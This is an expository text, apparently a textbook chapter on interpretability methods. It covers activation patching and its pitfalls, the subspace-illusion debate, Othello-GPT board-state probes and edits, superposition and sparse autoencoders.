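Self-repair is a special case of a more general problem, which is that the effect of one component may depend on the state of another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching components one at a time generally cannot detect this. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when an earlier head A outputs $u$ and a later head B outputs $v$, and write 0 for a head's normal output. They measure

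$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0),$$

which is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Suppose the normal logit difference is 3.0, changing B alone makes it 2.0 and changing A while holding B fixed makes it 2.5. If the effects simply add, changing both gives 1.5. If it gives 2.2 instead, $T = 0.7$, and B's separately measured effect was a poor guide.

In the median run, the typical size of $T$ for pairs of heads in the name task was 2.6% of B's usual effect, and the largest was 17%. So the heads' effects were nearly additive. However, Kadu and colleagues set B's output directly, so their test doesn't cover how A changes what B would otherwise write.

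### Results that change with the metric or the corruption

A patch that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, or only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Probability therefore exaggerates effects near 50%. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL and found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference on the same patches.

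Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. But the name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by no more than that. The measured drop of 0.022 was too small to meet the cut-off for detection, whereas the head showed up clearly in the logit difference.

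The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch can raise it without supplying the relevant information. In the Paris example, a patch that only erased the model's preference between the two cities would raise the difference from −3 to 0 and score $3/7$, or 0.43. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

The result also depends on which words differ between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", patching detected one of the three Name Movers. When they changed the names in the first clause instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. Patching several layers together can also inflate a peak. Restoring five adjacent MLP layers, in the style of Meng and colleagues, had 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each layer separately. It is safer to try several metrics and corruptions, starting with single layers, and to distrust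 any conclusion that depends on one combination.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching a subspace can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace to produce it. For example, suppose a feature $x$ is $+1$ on prompt A and $-1$ on prompt B, and the model's output is normally equal to $x$, which reaches the output by some other route. One layer also holds two numbers, $(h_1, h_2) = (x, 0)$, and adds $2h_2$ to the output. This layer normally contributes nothing, because $h_1$ tracks the feature but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

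Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$ to B's activation:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The layer now adds 2, and the output changes from $-1$ to $+1$, its value on prompt A. The diagonal patch has this effect because it uses the variation in the disconnected number to change the dormant one, creating a vector that neither prompt produces. Copying A's whole activation into B gives $(1,0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, and so does patching along $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone. The diagonal patch's effect therefore doesn't show that the layer stores the feature along $v$.

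This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such layer so that patching it would make the model name the wrong person in the name task. They did the same in the residual stream and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100% of that preference, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

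| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the effect depended mostly on the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three Name Movers' queries cannot read it. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They advise searching for directions in the residual stream, where no information at that token position can bypass the patch, and checking each direction in some way other than by its effect on the output.

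The same mechanism could explain the editing dispute. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect on the fact. ROME can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

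Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see what it describes as ordinary facts about representations that spread over many neurons. They argue that good directions can also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. If a third number, $h_3 = x$, is added to the layer above to carry the feature to the output, the direction $(0,0,1)$ is plainly the right one, yet by their calculation it keeps only 20% of its effect once its disconnected part is removed.

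That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If one rescales it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, both the good direction and the illusory one keep their full effect, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test alone cannot identify an illusion in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the three axes would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

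The evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, and that a model can lose half of its preference while its probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the preference, so losing half of it is a large effect for one component. But both groups found that the MLP carries little information about the names' positions, and that patching a direction in the residual stream flips 70% or more of the answers. They still disagree largely about how to describe a direction that can control a model's output without normally doing so. Under either description, a patch that changes the output is not enough to show that the model normally uses the patched direction.

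### Changing one property and nothing else

If an edit meant to change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural also disturbs other properties, nobody can tell which change affected the output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure this with a separate set of "validation" probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target property. *Selectivity* is how little it changes the others, which is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two,

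$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2CS}{C+S},$$

so an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but gets almost no credit.

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and afterward a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. Another probe reads the number of a different noun nearby, and its probability for "singular" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$, and reliability is about 0.74.

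Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the missing verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They drew the sentences from a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. They used 40% to train the validation probes, 40% for the editing probes and 20% for the test. Every method had a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear edits were more reliable in later layers.

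Methods that erase a property, as amnesic probing does, were far less reliable than methods that change its value, which is a good reason to replace "singular" with "plural" rather than delete grammatical number. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, which suggests that damage to other information was not the main cause of those effects. However, the evidence comes from one small model and two yes-or-no properties, and the probes used to validate the edits can miss the same information that other probes miss.

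### Controls

Any sufficiently large change to the activations will alter the output, so researchers need to compare an intervention with others to learn why it worked. They can add random vectors of the same length at the same place. If these change the answer as often as the chosen direction does, the effect is not specific to that direction. However, random vectors can be too weak a comparison, because most of them may point in directions along which activations hardly vary. A direction for some unrelated property, scaled to the same length, is a stricter test.

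Patching also needs several different donor prompts, which supply the inserted activations. If the original prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the patched component represents the city, a patch from "The Louvre is in" should keep the output as "Paris", and one from "The Kremlin is in" should change it to "Moscow". If the output is "Rome" with every donor, the patch is probably only removing information about the Eiffel Tower.

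Repeating the intervention in other layers shows whether the effect is specific to the proposed location, provided the comparison is fair. Kadu and colleagues compared heads from layers 7 and 8 with control heads from layers 0 to 3, so any difference could have come from depth alone. They could not resolve the comparison, because most of the effects measured in the control heads were too close to rounding error.

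Controls cannot test unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that a patch activates no dormant pathway. Lin and Liu audited ten papers, hand-picked from across the field, and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a score, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as sufficient support for those claims.

The most persuasive interventions produce a specific new answer that the researcher predicted in advance, on prompts not used to choose the direction. In a board game, the researcher can work out that prediction from the rules.

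## Does a model trained only on Othello moves represent the board?

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. Every trapped disc changes colour, and a single move can trap discs in several directions. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs wins.

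For example, suppose the black discs start on D4 and E5 and the white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with E3, the disc on E4 lies between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White now has one disc left, on D5, and can legally play only D3, F3 or F5.

A transcript of the game lists the squares played but not the discs flipped. In random games, a move flips 2.2 discs on average (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*). A reader of the transcript can work out who owns a square late in the game only by following everything that happened around it.

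### Training on lists of moves

The Othello experiments grew out of work on chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so they could stop a game halfway through a move and see how the model finished it. The top choice of a model trained on 200,000 games was a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece the player had actually moved, and 91.9% of the time for another piece that could have moved. When some of the training moves also named the type of piece, at least 99.6% of the model's answers to prompts such as "knight" correctly gave the square of a piece of that type that could move.

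An Othello move is a single square, so this kind of prompting isn't possible. Li and colleagues looked inside the network instead. For *Emergent World Representations*, they trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

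The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. These games involve no strategy, so the model only has to learn which moves are legal. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, of which they had about 140,000.

On new games, the top prediction of the model trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. This test is lenient because it considers only the top prediction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but grew with the number of moves, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

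Li and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised its training games. Every game opens with one of four moves, so they removed all the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on 20 million of the others. The new model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it could not have seen. Some of the same boards can arise after other openings, but the model never receives boards as input, so it could not have memorised them directly.

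### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes at each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship model | Random-game model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| MLP | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate near 26% is what a probe would get if it identified the occupied squares but guessed the colour of each disc at random. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 53% of the squares in the data hold a disc, and random guessing would get the colour wrong on half of those, or 26.5%. Occupied squares are easy to identify because a square is full from the moment its token appears in the transcript. The probes on the untrained network had about this error rate, so they had probably learned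 which squares were full and almost nothing about colour. Linear probes on the trained models were only slightly better.

The MLP probes were far more accurate on the trained model. Their error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. The probes cannot have worked out most of the board themselves, because they failed on an untrained network given the same moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

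### Changing a disc inside the network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a crow that can hear two people playing Othello but can't see their board. The crow starts calling out legal moves, and the players discover that it has laid out two sorts of seed in a grid that matches their game. To check whether the crow relies on the seeds, the players could swap one and listen to its next call. Li and colleagues did the equivalent with activations:

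1. Run the model on a partial game up to a chosen layer, and take the activation vector $x$ at the last move.
2. Choose one square, for example a white disc on E6, and define a target board $B'$ on which only that disc has changed.
3. Measure the mismatch $\mathcal{L}$ between the probe's reading $p(x)$ and the target board, and adjust the activations to reduce it:
$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$
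Repeat this several times. The method is the one used to train the probe, except that the probe now stays fixed and the activations change.
4. Run the next layer, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on the target board.

Step 4 is necessary because the next layer still receives information about the original board from unedited activations. In one example from Li and colleagues, the probe gave the disc's new colour right after the first edit, but gave the original colour again one layer later. The change persisted when they repeated the edit at later layers.

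They tested the method on 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. For a target board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

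Each wrong move counts twice in this score, because an illegal move in the list displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move per 17 boards. The starting figures show that changing one disc usually affects only a move or two, so the model could keep most of its original predictions.

Even so, this is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board. The probes were trained only on the contents of squares, and the editing procedure did not use a list of legal moves. Makelov and colleagues, in contrast, found their illusory directions by searching for whatever changed the output. After each edit, the rest of the network predicted legal moves for the new board, even when no game could have produced that board.

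Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain individual predictions. They changed the model's internal state for one square at a time, recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell, and coloured each square by the size of the fall. They call the result a latent saliency map. For the model trained on random games, the squares that stood out were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered to the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

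The maps can understate a disc's importance. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so the map may highlight neither. Within a line of several trapped discs, the map highlights only the one next to the new disc, because changing a disc further along to the mover's colour leaves a shorter line that still makes the move legal.

### Mine and yours, not black and white

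The nonlinear result seemed to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that features correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Olah predicted that the MLP probe was doing some computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, thought the representation was nonlinear. Nanda reports this disagreement in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* and finds that the representation is linear, as Olah predicted.

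The model records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The clue to this was a neuron in layer 5. On odd-numbered moves it seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black and White alternate, so in both cases the neuron was responding to one disc that belonged to the player about to move and one that belonged to the opponent. Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move, and it was almost perfect. A probe trained on positions with White to move pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

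The opening above shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. After Black plays E3, the disc on E4 is black and White is to move, so E4 is "yours". Suppose White replies with D3, which flips D4 but leaves E4 alone. Now Black is to move, and the same black disc is "mine". Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. An occupied square then has four possible descriptions:

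| To move | $p$ | Disc | $m$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | black |
| Black | +1 | yours | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | white |
| White | −1 | yours | −1 | black |

A linear probe computes $am + bp + c$ and outputs "black" if the result is positive. For the two black rows, $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$ must both be positive, so their sum, $2c$, must be positive. For the two white rows, $-a+b+c$ and $a-b+c$ must both be negative, so $2c$ must be negative. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfies both conditions. The colour is the product $mp$, which an MLP probe can compute from $m$ and $p$. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did this.

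Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The table shows each method's best accuracy at any layer. The baseline predicts each square's most common state at that point in the game.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
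| MLP probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe can read some of the board straight from the transcript, so the network does not account for all of the 99.6%. Brodjian and colleagues trained a similar model and measured how much linear probes reduced error compared with always guessing each square's most common state. A probe on the raw moves reduced the error by 79%, and a probe on the model's activations reduced it by 97.5%. Training mainly added information about the effect of the flips.

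### Editing by addition

If "mine" is a direction, adding a vector should be enough to edit a disc, without gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for the desired state to the residual stream at every layer. On 1,000 test boards, flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

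Chawla and colleagues, who repeated the intervention on their own models, warn that steering all the layers at once may change more than necessary. Editing a single layer can be enough. Brodjian and colleagues edited one layer once, making the smallest change that gave the linear probe the desired reading. They scored the model's predictions for the squares whose legality the edit should change, from −1 if the predictions matched the original board to +1 if they matched the edited one. The score rose from −0.93 to +0.82.

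The edits are not perfect. Over the whole board, Brodjian and colleagues' edit removed 70% of the prediction error. In the earlier case studies, Nanda had noticed that newly legal moves tended to stay less probable than other legal moves. As an illustration, Nanda mentions a move whose log probability rises from −11 (0.002%) to −4 (about 2%), when legal moves are normally near −2 (14%). A score that counts only the top $N$ moves can miss this shortfall.

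### Choosing the wrong variables

Li and colleagues were right that linear probes could not tell black discs from white ones, but wrong to infer that the model had no linear representation of the board. The rules treat the players alike, even though a spectator would naturally sort the discs by colour. If every disc changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. A model that predicts moves for both sides can therefore use the same rule throughout if it records whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent.

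Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on the variable the researcher chooses. In their example from physics, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

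The labels given to a probe are therefore a hypothesis about what the network represents, and high accuracy doesn't confirm that hypothesis if the probe is strong enough to compute the labels from other variables. The MLP probe was 98.7% accurate with the wrong labels, and edits based on it worked. If an MLP probe is much more accurate than a linear one, as Li and colleagues found, that is a good reason to look for different variables before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

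### Boards that can be read but not edited

An accurate linear probe for "mine" and "yours" at one layer doesn't guarantee that editing the activations there will change the model's predictions to match. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) ran the model on a partial game followed by one move, then changed its activations at one layer so that the probe would read the board produced by a different move. If the model used the board representation at that layer, its predictions should shift toward those it makes after the other move.

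These edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had almost no effect, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. Li and colleagues had also found that editing only the deepest layers failed, and suggested that too little computation remained to turn the new board into new moves. In Brodjian and colleagues' model, edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. By then the model has presumably worked out most of the legal moves, and the board in the residual stream is left over from an earlier step.

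Hazineh and colleagues found the same thing in very small models. A model with one layer and one head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from its activations, about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But editing the board representation did not steer the predictions of one-layer models. Only the output matrix follows that layer, and a weighted sum can't determine whether a line of discs ends in the right disc. Such a model probably predicts moves by a rougher method. A model with four layers and one head did respond to edits, much like the full-sized one.

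These failures are averages over 50 games using a single editing method, so another method might still work in those places. Even so, a claim that "the model uses its board" should specify a layer, because the board is equally readable in layers 6 and 8, but an edit changes the model's predictions only if it is made early enough.

### Structure shared between squares

The linear probes give 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. This list doesn't show how the directions for "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" are related, but some connection seems likely. Li and colleagues had already found that their probes' directions for neighbouring squares tended to lie close together when plotted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which retrained several other kinds of language model on Othello, also reports that these models can learn the spatial layout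 of the board.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this structure directly. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, which it shares across all the squares. A learned linear map $M$ turns the activations $h$ into a small matrix, and the probe then scores each combination of square and state:

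$$B = M(h), \qquad \text{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. It is still 99% accurate. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states reduced their accuracy to 85%, so the smaller probe's accuracy depends on the structure that Lee and colleagues assumed.

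The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, although the probe was trained without information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the vectors closest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board. To check whether this came from the model, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations in which each square and state had a random vector. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT and 24% for the artificial activations. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the statistics of Othello boards, but more of it comes from the model.

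Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths and tuned them separately for each test board, which makes the result look better than a fixed setting would. Edits with ordinary linear probes also did well here, so this test gives little reason to prefer one description over the other. Lee and colleagues show that the 192 directions are related in a simple way, which a list of separate linear probes would not reveal. They don't claim that Othello-GPT computes such products or keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activations.

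### Beyond a single prediction

Othello-GPT passes the first two tests from the lamp example, because its board state can be decoded and its predictions depend on that state. The dependence has been shown for particular layers, and it may be weaker at some stages of the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may be taking a shortcut when few empty squares remain. It still uses the board, though, because edits to the board state after move 30 reduced the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

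None of these experiments identifies the mechanism that computes the board or turns it into moves. The edits also test only the next prediction. A simulator would keep the changed disc in later positions, flip it when a later move trapped it, and use the updated board to find the moves after that. Brodjian and colleagues made an edit persist over several moves, but they did so by rewriting the history that the model reads. Cao and colleagues argue that decoding positions is weak evidence that a model has captured the rules by which one position leads to the next.

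The edits also don't test coherence, because each one starts from a single sequence of moves. Testing coherence requires comparing different sequences that lead to the same board with the same player to move, and models trained on championship games do badly on that comparison.

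## How can features be found when nobody knows what to look for?

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. With Othello-GPT, researchers began with the wrong labels, black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". That problem is manageable for a board of 64 squares, but nobody has a list of everything a general language model might represent. The alternative is to search the activations for structure without labels and work out afterwards what it means.

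### Neurons and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious place to start. Each MLP neuron produces one number per token, so a researcher can collect the inputs that give the highest numbers and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the common property is clear, as with the neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable, but often it isn't. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

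For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\phi_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \phi_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

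If only feature 1 is present, the activation is $\phi_1$, and its projections on the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A later layer that replaces negative values with zero outputs 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the same layer outputs $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features.

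The scheme therefore depends on features rarely occurring together. If three features each appear independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of the inputs, the figure is four in seven. Most topics in a language model's input are rare in this sense. For example, few sentences mention Tasmania, and fewer mention both Tasmania and Othello. Larger spaces can also fit many more features per dimension, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space rises exponentially with its dimension.

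Both numbers in this example are polysemantic. The second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. But the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features could lie along the perpendicular directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. A rotation would separate them. The essay's other two possibilities are harder to undo. The network may represent a feature nonlinearly, or its representation may not divide into features.

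### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right account, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to do this. Barez and colleagues trace it back to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, some of it from the 1990s. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

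where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first step, the encoder, produces a strength $f_i$ for each feature in the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as $x$ has numbers. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, normally fixed at length 1, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

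$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

For the three directions above, an SAE that uses $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ in both its encoder and its decoder rebuilds each single-feature input perfectly with one active feature. But training then shrinks that feature's strength. If the true strength is 1 and the SAE outputs $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE outputs 0.9. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty $\lambda a$ and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

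A trained SAE's features have no labels, so researchers or a language model read the passages on which a feature is strongest and write a description of it. The description is a hypothesis. To learn whether the model being studied uses the feature, researchers still have to intervene, for example by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a vector. It takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's *output*, again through a large set of features of which only a few are active. The loss is the same, except that the target is $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. An SAE can show that one feature is present before an MLP and another after it, but connecting the two still requires tracing through the MLP's neurons, which are hard to interpret. A transcoder replaces those neurons,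 so a researcher can follow fixed weights from one layer's features to the next. This is why attribution graphs, a kind of circuit diagram, are built on transcoders.

### Board games as an answer key

Nobody has a true list of the features in ordinary text to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so researchers rely on indirect signs of quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how sensible its features look. Othello and chess avoid this problem. Linear probes and edits have already established that Othello-GPT represents the state of each square along a direction and uses that information, so a good SAE should find the same directions without labels.

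The first results were poor. Huben trained an SAE on Othello-GPT in 2024 and found 9 features that accurately identified the state of a square, whereas supervised probes could find 180. SAEs trained from different random starting values kept finding the same easier features, for squares in the centre and corners of the board.

Karvonen and colleagues, also in 2024, turned this kind of test into two scores and applied them to chess and Othello models. For *coverage*, they find the SAE feature that best predicts each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on F3", and average the F1 scores of these features over all the properties. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds). For *board reconstruction*, they pick features with a precision of at least 95%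 and use them together to fill in the board in new games.

The two scores can differ a lot. For example, one feature might detect a knight on F3 in the opening and another a knight on F3 later, each with perfect precision and each active in half of the positions with a knight there. Each feature has an F1 score of 0.67, so coverage for this property is also 0.67, but the two features together reconstruct it without error. In both games, SAEs scored much better on the trained model than on one with random weights. They did not match linear probes on either score, so they missed information about the board that the probes could recover.

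Part of the explanation may be that a board is not sparse. Each square is in one of three states, so exactly 64 of the 192 combinations of square and state are true in any given position. SAE training penalizes each active feature, so representing the whole board would incur a large penalty. Most features of ordinary text are active much less often, and SAEs may do better there. Still, the model demonstrably relies on these board directions, and SAEs, which are meant to discover a model's own variables, mostly failed to find them.

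*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to SAEs. Du and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of an Othello-GPT with ten seeds. From each, they kept the 50 best features that classified a square's state with an AUROC above 0.7, then mapped the squares that appeared most often among these features. In layer 1 these were mainly corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4 the centre, where discs flip frequently, became more prominent. They conclude that SAEs give a more robust and better separated picture than linear probes.

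The comparison doesn't really support that, because an AUROC of 0.7 is a low threshold compared with probes that label over 99% of squares correctly, and the two sets of maps measure different things. The SAE maps count how often a square appears among the best features, while the probe maps count the MLP neurons whose weights roughly align with a probe's direction.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that indicate a stable disc, meaning one that no later move can flip. The candidates clustered in layers 2 to 4 but varied with the seed, and the researchers accept that these features may respond to corners and edges, where stable discs are common. The labels are also doubtful. A game provides ground truth only for properties that are defined correctly, and the rule given for an edge disc requires it to be next to a stable disc but doesn't mention colour. If Black holds A1 and White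 holds B1, Black can still flip B1 by playing C1.

### How dictionaries go wrong

The number of features an SAE finds depends on the size of its dictionary. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary, and three narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This effect, called feature splitting, needn't be harmful, since "dog" and "spaniel" are both reasonable concepts, but it means that an SAE can't be used to count a model's features.

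Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a worse problem. A feature may seem to indicate that a word begins with S, yet fail to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" already includes that information. The sparsity term encourages this. Let $s$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $w$ a perpendicular direction for "short", so that the activation for that word is $s + w$. Two separate features, each with strength 1, add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single merged feature along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss and training tends to produce it. The feature for S then has an exception that its strongest examples don't reveal, so a monitor that relies on it can miss cases without warning.

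The features in a dictionary also depend on the random values training starts from. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs that differed only in these values shared about 30% of their features. Both had about 131,000 features and were trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. If a dictionary simply listed what the model represents, the overlap should have been far greater.

A feature that looks interpretable may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the standard automated scores for how well a feature matches its description were about as high as for trained transformers. Even an untrained network gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on only one word, which is easy to describe. These scores therefore need a random-network baseline, as probe accuracy does.

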